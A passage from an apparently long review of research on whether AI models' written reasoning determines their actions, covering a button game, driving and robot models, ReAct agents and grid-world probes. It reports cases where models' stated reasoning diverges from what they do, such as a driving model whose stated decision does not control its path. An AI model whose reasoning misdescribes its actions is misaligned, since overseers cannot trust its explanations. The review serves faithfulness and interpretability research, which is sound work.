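where $\bar r_a$ is its average reward so far and $n_a$ the number of times the model has pressed it. An untried button has an infinite score. In one example, green has a score of 2.41, red 1.45 and blue −0.91, while yellow and orange are untried. The rule requires yellow or orange, but a greedy player would press green again.

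The researchers counted the model's reasoning as correct if its calculations ranked the right button highest, which happened 87% of the time. When its reasoning was correct, the model still chose the greedy button 58% of the time and the right one only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choices.) The problem seems to be largely that the model tries too few new buttons. When Schmied and colleagues made it try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the rule itself.

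The gap is easier to interpret in this game than in a robot's task. The model acts by writing the name of a button, so it can't fumble the action, and it doesn't need a camera image to know the situation. Nothing changes between its reasoning and its choice, so its plan can't become outdated. Of the three causes above, the only one left is that the model is pursuing something else. A robot that writes a correct step and then fails may have any of the three problems, so the 21% can't be used to estimate how often robots ignore their own reasoning.

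Even in such a simple game, the gap could arise because the model decides on yellow and then presses green, or because it calculates the scores correctly and still decides on green. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separated these possibilities in simulated poker. When a program guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to act against it 26.4% of the time. When the model had to state its decision on a separate line, the figure was 0.7%. Most of the apparent gap came from passing remarks such as "I could call here", which the program had mistaken for decisions.

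Wang did find a gap one step earlier, where Haiku would estimate its chances, restate the rule correctly and then announce a decision that didn't follow from them. In 99.5% of these cases, it chose a more cautious move than its rule required. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. Gemma may have made the same kind of error with its buttons. Schmied and colleagues scored its calculations and its final choice but no separate statement of what it had decided, so their results can't rule this out.

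The gap also depends on the model. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models call a tool when they have correctly judged that they need one. For one version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, cases of correct judgment and wrong action were 43 percentage points more common than the reverse. For the version trained to reason at length first, the difference was 2 points. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) looks for a similar gap in grid worlds, where an agent's moves change its situation.

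## Removing or replacing the reasoning in driving and robot models

An evaluator can expose a shortcut like the one at the locked door by changing the text and watching what the model does next. Let $o$ be the observation, $r$ the reasoning the model wrote and $r'$ a text that the evaluator puts in its place. The comparison is between

$$p(a \mid o, r) \quad \text{and} \quad p(a \mid o, r').$$

If the two are the same for every $r'$, the text has no influence on the action $a$, however well the two agree.

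### What an edit can establish

The method comes from research on models that answer questions. Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose work *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises, added text to a prompt that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted, and their reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), they inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it and then looked at the answer. They also replaced the reasoning with dots. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives a strict version of that test, in which $\hat y$ is the answer after the original reasoning and $\hat y_{\ldots}$ the answer after three dots:

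$$\mathcal{F} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat y_{\ldots} \neq \hat y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A score of 0 counts as unfaithful, but this rule can mislead in both directions. A robot that always wrote its reasoning in training has never had to act after three dots, so it may act differently simply because the input is unfamiliar. If its action stays the same, it may have relied on the camera only because the reasoning it would otherwise have used was missing.

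Training a second model without any reasoning text avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. But this shows only whether the task requires the text, and a model can use text it doesn't need. The most direct way to test whether a model uses the text is to insert fluent text that calls for a different action. Even then, the model may be right to ignore the inserted text if it contradicts what the camera shows.

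### Driving with parts removed

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, ran both kinds of test on driving models. Their dataset, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded human driving, and covers 61 types of situation. Each sample contains camera images and text giving the car's current motion, its motion over the past three seconds, and a navigation point on the road ahead. The model should respond with an analysis of lanes, lights, weather and road users, a driving decision, and the car's positions and velocities for the next three seconds.

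GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for the training data. As in several datasets described earlier, the model received the human driver's future path and instructions not to reveal it. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 samples and rejected two.

Song and colleagues then trained several versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model with seven billion parameters, leaving out different parts of the data. They tested each on 200 scenarios from each of 14 types. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the plan moves the car in a simulator, and the car loses points for collisions, leaving the road, speeding and rough driving. These are the results for three seconds:

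| Images | Reasoning | Motion and navigation inputs | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average error at end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All | 92.56 | 92.38 | 1.02 m |
| Yes | No | All | 92.58 | 92.60 | 1.02 m |
| No | No | All | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.98 m |
| Yes | Yes | No past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 2.08 m |
| Yes | Yes | Navigation only | 57.70 | 81.32 | 4.05 m |
| Yes | Yes | None | 54.56 | 79.19 | 4.60 m |

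The model did equally well with and without reasoning, and a version with neither reasoning nor images did as well as the complete model. The version with reasoning had slightly fewer collisions than the version without it (2.15% against 2.55%). But with LLaVA-1.6 as the base model, the version with reasoning and images had more collisions than the one with neither.

In a further test, Song and colleagues let the complete model write its reasoning as usual, then replaced the final decision with an incompatible one from another scenario before the model generated its path. The model scored 92.39 open-loop and 92.17 closed-loop, almost the same as before. Replacing the images with those of a contradictory scene made just as little difference. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the motion inputs largely determine the path.

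The open-loop score is too coarse to settle this alone. A path can pass the distance criteria if its average error is below 8 metres and few of its plans are ever more than 6 metres off, so a path one lane to the side could get full marks. For the trained versions, the errors in metres support the same conclusion as the scores, but Song and colleagues report only scores for the inserted decision. The closed-loop test gives zero for straying more than 30 centimetres outside the drivable area, so a car that obeyed an order to turn off the road would have done badly. The model therefore clearly didn't carry out the inserted decisions in full, but its path may have shifted a little.

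### How much is left to reason about in three seconds

A car's present speed and direction largely determine where it will be in three seconds. At 10 metres per second, it travels 30 metres in that time. The camera images show a single moment, so no amount of reasoning about them would reveal the car's speed. The 38-point drop without the text inputs therefore mainly shows that a planner needs the car's speed as an input. In closed-loop driving, which doesn't require the car to match the human's exact path, the same model lost only 13 points.

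In scenarios where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the model without images scored 90.81 open-loop and the complete model 90.14. The model without images had no information about the pedestrian, but the human driver did and had probably already slowed down or stopped, so the past motion in the test inputs contained the human's reaction. The navigation point must reveal many turns in the same way. With such inputs, reasoning can add little, and training does not push a model to use its own text.

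There is no sign that reasoning helps more at three seconds than at one, though a longer horizon might leave more to reason about. The scores with and without reasoning were 98.91 and 98.89 at one second and stayed equally close up to three. The complete model had no advantage in harder scenarios either, scoring 91.31 against 91.53 for the model without images. The test lacks moments when the past motion doesn't determine the next move, such as when a light has just changed or a child has just stepped into the road.

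Song and colleagues accept that the high scores partly reflect a weak benchmark. Even so, the result with the inserted decision means this model's text is a poor guide to why it drives as it does, since the decision it states evidently doesn't control the car. It is less certain how far this applies to other models. The four driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested did use their cameras, so they weren't driving from past motion alone, but their written reasoning mattered far less than the camera images.

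Reinforcement learning did not restore the link between the model's text and its path. Song and colleagues trained the complete model on 1,000 further samples, with rewards for accurate positions, accurate velocities and the right format, and it scored 92.25. These rewards did not depend on whether the path followed the text, so the result isn't surprising. They also tried a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users actually present. The model learned to mention most of them, but false motion inputs still disrupted its path almost as much as before.

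### Attention and a mirrored history

Song and colleagues also looked inside the model after reinforcement learning. When a language model writes a token, it assigns a weight, called attention, to each earlier token, and these weights control how much information it draws from each. If $\bar a_j$ is the total attention that the planned path pays to token $j$, the share that goes to a source $S$, such as the reasoning, is

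$$G_S = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} \bar a_j}{\sum_{\text{all } j} \bar a_j}.$$

These are the shares while the model writes its path:

| Source | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Motion and navigation inputs | 11.5% | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.1% | 21.1% | 19.4% |

The remaining attention goes to other text. The reasoning gets more attention than the motion and navigation inputs everywhere except in the final layer, so Song and colleagues' interpretation that planning relies almost exclusively on those inputs is too strong. However, the reasoning is also much longer, which raises its total, so its share per word is smaller.

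Attention is a poor measure of influence. A model can draw information from a token without that information changing its choice. A source that gets little direct attention may still matter, because its information can reach the path indirectly, for instance from the image through the reasoning. In this study, the reasoning received about a fifth of the attention, yet replacing the decision in it barely changed the scores.

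Song and colleagues' history-inversion probe is more informative. They left the car's current motion alone but mirrored the sideways part of its past motion, so that a car that had merged from the left seemed to have come from the right. The planned manoeuvre changed direction, but the reasoning still fitted the images and supported the original manoeuvre, contradicting the planned path in every output they inspected. The probe doesn't edit the text, and it shows that past motion can reverse the path without affecting the reasoning, as we would expect if past motion were a shortcut. It can't show how often the reasoning and path would disagree in ordinary traffic, because a real car would never produce a history that conflicts with its current motion in this way.

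A related probe adds a false sideways velocity, equal to a fraction $\delta$ of the car's speed $v$. Song and colleagues divide the shift in the path's end point by the distance that the false velocity alone would carry the car in the planning time $T$:

$$\text{RID} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lVert p_i - \tilde p_i \rVert}{\delta\, v_i\, T}.$$

At $\delta = 0.02$, the ratio of the path's actual drift to the drift implied by the false velocity was 1.00. At $\delta = 0.1$ it was 2.17, and the end point moved by 5.89 metres. GPT-4o, which had no driving training, had a ratio of 1.35. Song and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a sign of shortcut learning. Some reaction is reasonable, since a still image can't disprove a velocity reading, but a path that drifts twice as far as the false reading implies is harder to defend.

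### Correcting a robot's text

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) for robot arms to write out its reasoning before each action. The model restates the task, lists the steps, names the current step, gives a simple movement such as "move left", and states where the gripper and the objects are in the image. This reasoning takes about 350 tokens, while the action takes seven.

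On a real arm, this model succeeded in 66% of trials. The success rate was 44% for OpenVLA, which was trained on the same robot data without reasoning, and 48% for a version that reasoned only about the steps. From an unfamiliar camera angle, the rates were 64%, 30% and 48%, respectively. With the familiar angle, most of the gain over OpenVLA came from the text about movements and positions, which is much closer to the action than a plan is.

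Zawalski and colleagues then let an operator interrupt the robot once per run on the hardest tasks to correct it with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to include the remark, and the robot acted on the new text for five steps. Success rose from 32% to 80%. Similar corrections were much less helpful to two models that don't write out their reasoning, even though ChatGPT worked the corrections into the instruction.

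When the researchers changed the text, the robot's behaviour changed too. The experiment has no control in which the operator interrupts with useless feedback, but an interruption alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 48 points. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the text mattered. If ChatGPT changed "move left" to "move right", the operator was in effect steering the arm, and the robot might still have ignored a correction to its reasons. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the model could write one plan and follow another, though they found that text and actions often agreed.

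### Switching the text off

OpenVLA differs from this robot both in its training and in what it writes at run time, so the 22-point gain could come from either. The comparison by Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, described earlier for the standard LIBERO-90 tasks, separates the two. They also made the tasks harder by moving the objects and adding distracting ones, and they ran a real arm 111 times with each of four models:

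| Training | Writes reasoning at run time | LIBERO-90, average of three versions | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning first, then actions | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning before the action, left out of some examples | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning before every action | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, nearly all of the nine-point gain remains when the model generates no text at run time. On the real robot, the better of the two models that generate no text keeps 19 of the 27 points gained. With so few trials, the eight-point loss could be due to chance, but the 17-point gap between those two models probably isn't.

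Written reasoning seems to help most when the robot has to find an unfamiliar object. When asked to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, the model that wrote its reasoning succeeded in 66.7% of trials, and the models that wrote none succeeded in at most 22.2%. When asked to move one object to the left or right of another, the model that wrote its reasoning succeeded in 75% of trials, and the models that wrote none succeeded in 100%. Each of these figures comes from only a few trials.

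Chen, Belkhale and colleagues think that learning to write the reasoning gives the model better internal representations, which it can then use without writing anything. If so, the same representation may produce both the sentence "the mug is on the left" and the movement to the left. Deleting the sentence would then leave the movement unchanged, even though the sentence accurately described what guided the arm. Edits can therefore show that a text takes no part in producing an action, but not that it misdescribes the process that does. In DriveMind, the mirrored history is needed to show that the text and the path diverge.

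### When the instruction and the reasoning disagree

The best evidence that written reasoning can govern a robot comes from Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They worked with DeepThinkVLA, the model whose finger movements Karnik and colleagues compared with its text. A program replaced object names, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". It could do this in the instruction or in the reasoning. In a fourth condition, the robot had the wrong instruction but received the reasoning that it would have written for the right one. These are the results from 600 runs each on LIBERO-Goal:

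| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Based on the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two conditions have the same instruction and starting scenes, so the 48-point difference must come from the inserted reasoning or from the way Trinh and colleagues inserted it. Their procedure duplicated the markers around the text, but these markers contain no information about the goal, so they can't direct the robot to it. Performance improved on all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points.

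Trinh and colleagues predicted before the run that correct reasoning would bring the robot to within 5 to 15 points of its normal performance, but it fell 38 points short. When only the reasoning was wrong, the robot still completed the original task about three times out of four. The instruction evidently has a strong influence of its own, which the reasoning can only partly override.

The choice of LIBERO-Goal matters because its ten tasks share one scene, so the camera images don't show which one the robot should do. In an earlier run across four sets of tasks, wrong names in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal and by 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others, where the scene or the type of task reveals more of the goal. This fits the explanation suggested above for DriveMind, that written reasoning has the most influence when it contains information the model can't easily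 get elsewhere.

Karnik and colleagues may have found so little connection between this robot's text and its finger movements because the text can determine which object the arm goes for, while the camera determines when the fingers close. Other models may rely on their text to a different degree. Trinh and colleagues cite a study in which GraspVLA, given reasoning that didn't match its instructions, did the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never did the task in the instructions.

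Training can strengthen the connection between reasoning and action. According to *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), training a model to copy written reasoning isn't enough. When the researchers changed how the robot's actions played out, a model that had only copied reasoning lost 32.0 points, and one without reasoning lost 31.6. The paper instead proposes rewarding the whole sequence of reasoning and action for completing the task. DriveMind's reinforcement learning did not strengthen the connection, perhaps because its model could earn the reward from the motion inputs alone.

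*ARC* (2026) instead changes the training text to link each action to the present state and the action's intended effect. Its premise is that a robot model can meet its training target for language while still predicting movements from vision. After this training, the part of the model that produces movements attends more to the text. This is encouraging but, as DriveMind illustrates, doesn't establish that the text has more influence on the movements.

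### The example thoughts in ReAct

In the household tasks of ALFWorld, the agent picks its next step from text descriptions, so motor skill plays no part. ReAct's prompt shows the model two solved tasks with thoughts between the actions. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, changed these examples in several ways. In one version, a stock phrase with no information about the task replaced every thought. In another, the examples included failed actions and no advice on what to do next. In a third, both examples solved a different type of task:

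| Model | Original prompt | Stock phrase | Failed actions | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 30% | 43.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 41% | 47% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 36.6% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 30% | 53.3% | 6.6% |

For the three GPT models, the content of the example thoughts made little difference or even hurt performance. The striking results in the last column support Verma and colleagues' view that these models were largely imitating the examples.

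Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models with the original prompt, doesn't fit the paper's general conclusion that the content of the thoughts isn't what makes ReAct work. It succeeded on 34 of 60 tasks with the original prompt, but on only 18 when the thoughts had no content. The paper mentions this decline but keeps its conclusion.

Verma and colleagues' baselines are also low. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) reports that the original ReAct prompt reached 78.4% with a version of GPT-3, in addition to the 71% mentioned earlier. Verma and colleagues used other models, and none came close to these rates. Because their agents rarely succeeded, removing the thoughts tells us little about agents that succeed most of the time.

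More importantly, Verma and colleagues edited the examples in the prompt, not the thoughts the agent wrote during its own task. An agent shown empty thoughts will probably write empty thoughts, and if it does just as well, it didn't need better ones. This doesn't show whether an agent that writes "I should look in the fridge" acts on that sentence. They found that 40% of the actions GPT-3.5 Instruct took directly after a thought were invalid, which suggests a weak connection between the two, but all these models date from 2024 or earlier. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports a newer grid-world test in which reasoning transplanted from another decision pulled the model towards that decision's action.

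### Reasoning without words

If most of the benefit of reasoning comes from training on it, developers have little reason to make a robot write it out at run time. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues' model chose about one action per second when it wrote out its reasoning, while their models that didn't write any chose more than three. Bai and colleagues, who replaced the words with internal numerical states, argue that reasoning helps because it has a useful intermediate structure, which needn't be verbal.

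Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, go further and argue that language is the wrong medium for controlling a robot. A sentence such as "finish the first subtask, then the second" stays the same while the robot makes many separate movements, so it gives little information about which one to make now. This offers a milder explanation for weak links between text and movement. Even if editing the text leaves a short stretch of movement unchanged, the subgoal may still guide the robot over ten seconds while being almost no help in predicting the next half-second.

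One model produces a series of numerical "thoughts" that nobody translates into words. During training, a second copy of the model has to predict the right movements from the same thoughts, and the first copy is penalised if the second can't. The design also blocks some of the ways the model could choose movements without using its thoughts. On LIBERO-PRO, a set of deliberately altered tasks, its average success rate was 64%, compared with 58% for π0.5, a leading VLA. The gap was larger when objects were in new places (39.3% compared with 26.8%) or the task had changed (37.1% compared with 24.8%).

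Wu, Matsushima and Ota describe such thoughts as verifiable, but the check is narrow. The second copy is a running average of the first, so the two are nearly the same model. The second copy's success shows that the thoughts contain information useful for moving, but not what they mean or whether a person or an unrelated model could understand them.

When a model's thoughts are numerical, an evaluator has no stated subgoal to run through a search program and there is no text for a judge model to assess, but the evaluator can still intervene on the thoughts. For example, they could take the thoughts from a run in which the robot fetches the soup, insert them into a run in which it should fetch the butter, and see which one it picks up. If it picks up the soup, the thoughts control the choice of object. To read that choice before the robot acts, the evaluator would need a probe, a small classifier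 trained on the model's internal states.

How much is lost by removing a model's stated reasoning depends on the purpose the reasoning served. DriveMind's models would lose an explanation that could mislead a reader about why the car moved. A robot like the one Trinh and colleagues tested would lose more, because an operator who saw the wrong object named in its text could redirect the arm by correcting the text.

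## Comparing reports, internal states and choices in a grid world

When a robot goes for the wrong object, it may have misread the scene, pursued the wrong goal or failed to act on what it knew. These causes are hard to separate in a real kitchen, where nobody can list every possible situation and the best move in each. A program can list these for a small grid world. Okcu, Wang and colleagues used such a world in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* to compare a model's answers about its situation, the information in its internal activations and the moves it makes.

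Their grid resembles the locked-door example. It is nine squares by nine, a locked door blocks the way to a goal square, and the agent must step on a key before it can open the door. The model, gpt-oss-20b, is a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. At each step, its prompt contains the whole grid as text and whether the agent has the key, but nothing about earlier moves. The model then writes its reasoning and answers up, down, left or right. Okcu and colleagues recorded 3,194 decisions from 200 runs, all in the same layout. For comparison, they also had the model pick a move at each step without any reasoning.

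### Probes, questions and inferred values

Okcu and colleagues trained separate probes to read the agent's square, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The probes see the activations at only three tokens, either the last three of the prompt or the last three of the reasoning. These are their accuracies on states left out of their training:

| Information | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
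|---|---|---|
| Agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Square, to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The agent can stand on 39 squares, so a random guess would be right 2.6% of the time. The two perfect scores mean little, because the prompt contains the answers. The lower scores after reasoning mean that the last three tokens of the reasoning hold less of this information in a form the probes can read. The model may not have lost track of its position, since the grid is still in its prompt. Okcu and colleagues combine the probes' outputs into a probability for each of the 142 possible states and call the result the model's belief.

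They also asked the model direct questions, such as whether the square to its left was a wall. Each question is a separate query, so it may prompt the model to work out something that played no part in its move. In 33 states chosen to study failures, the model correctly answered 93.9% of the questions about walls but only 67.4% of those about whether the key was next to it. Taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy on the key questions to 97.0%, so scoring a single answer can badly underestimate what the model can report.

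Finally, they inferred from the model's moves how much it values each state. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for values that would make the observed choices sensible. If $g(s)$ is the value of state $s$ and $T(s,a)$ the state that move $a$ leads to, the method assumes that the model chooses $a$ with probability

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp g(T(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp g(T(s,a'))}$$

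and adjusts $g$, a weighted sum of activations, to fit the moves. The fit is poor. On new states, the values predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it, where blind guessing would get 25%.

In a separate grid with four rooms, a value model of this kind reached 45.4% when fitted to the agent's moves and 96.0% when fitted to optimal ones. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a cleaner ordering of good and bad moves than the agent's behaviour does. But if the activations encode only the agent's position, the value model could have learned the best route from its training labels.

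### Value lost against the model's own belief

The belief-action gap combines these measurements. It is the expected value of the best single move under the decoded belief $q$, minus the expected value of the move the agent actually made, $a_t$:

$$R = \max_{a} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a_t))\right].$$

Suppose, in an invented case, that the agent must be on square A or square B. The table gives the value of each move on each square, and its expected value under two different beliefs:

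| Move | On A | On B | Belief 70% A, 30% B | Belief 50% A, 50% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

If the belief is 70% A and the agent goes right, the gap is 3.8 − 2.6 = 1.2. An agent that knew its square would go up on A and right on B, for an average of 4.7, so perfect information would be worth another 0.9. The two numbers add up to a total regret of 2.1. (Okcu and colleagues' own illustration spreads the belief over nine squares. There, the best move is worth 3.95 and the chosen one 2.47, which gives a gap of 1.48.)

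These are the averages in the experiment, for all decisions and for the 762 in states that the probes had not seen in training:

| Quantity | All, before reasoning | All, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

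The gap fell by more than 40% after reasoning, even though the decoded belief had become less precise. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning can make a move fit the available information better without making that information more precise.

However, part of the fall may be an artefact. In the invented case, an even split between A and B makes both moves worth 3.0, so the gap disappears and the value of perfect information rises to 1.5, although the agent has still moved right. Blurring a belief tends to shrink the gap and raise the value of information, and the decoded belief did blur after reasoning. The total is a plain average over states, so blurring doesn't inherently lower it, and in new states it hardly changed. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two columns may be on different scales. The drop from 0.467 to 0.268 is consistent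 with better use of information, but it is weak evidence for it.

### The choice settles halfway through the text

To see when a move takes shape, Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision. At each cut they added a fixed ending that forces an answer, and read off the probability of each of the four moves. If $\hat a_k$ is the most probable move at cut $k$, the model has committed at the earliest cut after which this move never changes:

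$$k^{\text{com}} = \min\{k : \hat a_{k'} = \hat a_k \ \text{for all } k' \ge k\}.$$

Over 1,276 decisions, the median point of commitment was 49% of the way through the text, with 524 tokens remaining. The average probability of the final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

The model usually stated its choice long after its preference had settled. For 753 decisions, Okcu and colleagues could identify a concluding sentence that named the final move and was followed by no mention of another move. The preference had settled before that sentence in 752 of them, by a median of 523 tokens. However, only 37% of decisions settled before the first mention of a candidate move, which came at a median of 30% of the way through the text.

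The model's preference can also change after it seems settled. The model switched its preferred move six times on average before committing to one. Even when it gave its eventual move more than 90% probability, there was a 9% chance that it would switch at least once more, so the last switch can be identified only in hindsight.

The same thing happens outside grid worlds. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that gpt-oss-20b typically settled on its answers to maths, logic and science questions 43 to 68% of the way through its reasoning, and the shift often happened within a single sentence. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared forced answers and probes with the guesses of another model that read the unfinished reasoning. The first two revealed the final answer well before the other model could find it in the text.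 The lead was much larger on questions that mainly require recall than on graduate-level science questions.

### Reasoning from another square

Because the choice settles so early, Okcu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning text affects the move or only describes a choice already made. They combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had ended in a different move, cut that reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length, and forced the model to answer. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60 to 67% to the move originally paired with the reasoning and 13 to 17% to the move originally paired with the prompt. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning produced the intended change in only 1% of cases.

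So the model mostly followed text about a different situation, even though its prompt contained the correct grid. The result for the earliest cut is puzzling, because in ordinary reasoning the move the model eventually chose had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the text. The decisions in these pairs may have been unusually easy.

In a second experiment, Okcu and colleagues added a short remark to the model's own reasoning, in the first person, that the correct move was the one it currently ranked second. They then forced an answer. These are the results for the 201 cases in which the suggested move was not the one the model had originally ended up making:

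| Probability of the original final move at the cut | Model switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral remark of similar form changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from the remark's content.

In both experiments, the model had to answer at the cut without reasoning further. In the second, the forced answer came right after a sentence that named a move, so some of the switches may be mostly copying. With a few hundred more tokens, the model might have rechecked the grid and rejected the suggested move, but Okcu and colleagues did not test this.

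Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did let models continue after an inserted error, invented fact or irrelevant passage. Their nine reasoning models nearly always recovered, but reasoned for longer. The test used only problems that all nine had already solved. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), artificial edits also had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with passages the model had generated itself. The switching rates in the grid therefore show how strongly the text affects the model's preference at that moment, and probably overstate how often a false remark would change its final move.

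### How text can come late and still matter

A model's written reasoning can strongly affect its choice of move even if the model announces the move long after it has come to prefer it. The earlier sentences help form the preference, and the concluding sentence reports it. At every point, the model computes its preference from the prompt and everything it has written so far. Suppose it writes that the door is locked, that it has no key and that the key lies to the south. Those sentences may be enough to make "down" its preferred move, even if it writes "so I should go down" only 500 tokens later.

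The content of the reasoning fits this account. Before commitment, 68% of the sentences read or reconstruct the grid, compared with 29% afterwards, while the share that works on a solution rises from 25% to 45%. (These labels come from gpt-oss-20b itself, and a check against human labels found them only moderately precise.)

Scalena and colleagues provide more direct evidence from competition maths. They altered 20% of the numbers in the reasoning up to the point where gpt-oss-20b settled on an answer, then forced it to answer. It still gave its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered only numbers after that point. The earlier text evidently had most of the influence on the answer in these problems.

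The inserted remarks show that late text can affect the model's choice. If the model's own later sentences usually agree with a preference it has already settled on, they will usually leave the choice unchanged. An evaluator who wants to know what produced a move should therefore test the sentences that describe the situation as well as the one that announces the decision.

### Walking into a wall it had reported

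In three decisions, the agent tried to walk into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly answered that the square in that direction was blocked. Confusing left with right would not easily explain this, because the question and the move used the same direction words. A blocked move leaves the agent in place, and because its prompt contains no history, the next prompt is identical.

These cases resemble the knowing-doing gap in Schmied and colleagues' button game, but they are only three decisions from a set chosen to study failures. The separate questions also drew the model's attention to the wall. During its original reasoning, the model may never have checked that square, even though it could have worked out the answer. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests agents that manage a simulated inventory, also objects that this kind of evidence doesn't establish how much a correct belief was worth.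 A collision in the grid wastes at least one step, while a wrong turn in a corridor could waste many.

Okcu and colleagues also looked for a link between the model's reports and changes in its preferred move. Throughout its reasoning, they asked it six questions about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door. The model changed its preferred move 682 times, but an answer became right or wrong in only 14 of those changes. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers remained correct. However, the questions cover only the immediate surroundings. A model can know that the squares above and to the right are free and still be wrong about which leads to the key, so the model may have changed its beliefs about the route instead.

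The reports helped predict mistakes. Adding them to a forecast based on the model's current preferences and its progress through the text made the forecast better at identifying when the model would soon switch from an optimal preference to a worse one.

### Decoded maps, plans and a useless key

Results from one grid layout may not hold in others. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with few or many walls. Their probe predicts what a square contains from the model's activations and the square's coordinates. Applying it to every square produces a decoded map. The maps were about 75% accurate before reasoning and 60% after it. They usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but showed the walls poorly.

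Arghal and colleagues then checked the agent's moves against its decoded map and found that, on average, 82.5% were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% would have been optimal on the decoded map. The researchers infer that many failures come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid, and that the agent was still pursuing its goal.

Their other figures make this less certain. About 87% of the moves were optimal in the real grid, so the real grid accounts for the agent's behaviour better than the decoded map does. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61 to 87% were right in the real grid, depending on the grid's size, so the probe probably causes many of the errors in the maps. Arghal and colleagues get a better match when they allow several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives each move more chances to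 count as optimal.

They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it. But it was better at getting all of the first five moves right when it used the activations before reasoning, succeeding 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode but the longer plan harder. This is consistent with the model having just chosen a single move, since it will receive a new prompt before the next one.

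In grids with a key and a locked door, the agent reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. It can carry out an instrumental subgoal, a step that is useful only for reaching something else. But the prompt told it to fetch the key first if a door blocked its path, so the experiment doesn't show that it can work out the subgoal on its own.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. The agent made few mistakes in these grids, and 75% of them were moves towards the key. In other grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the useless key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association when the task makes the key irrelevant.

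### Information a probe can read and a model may not use

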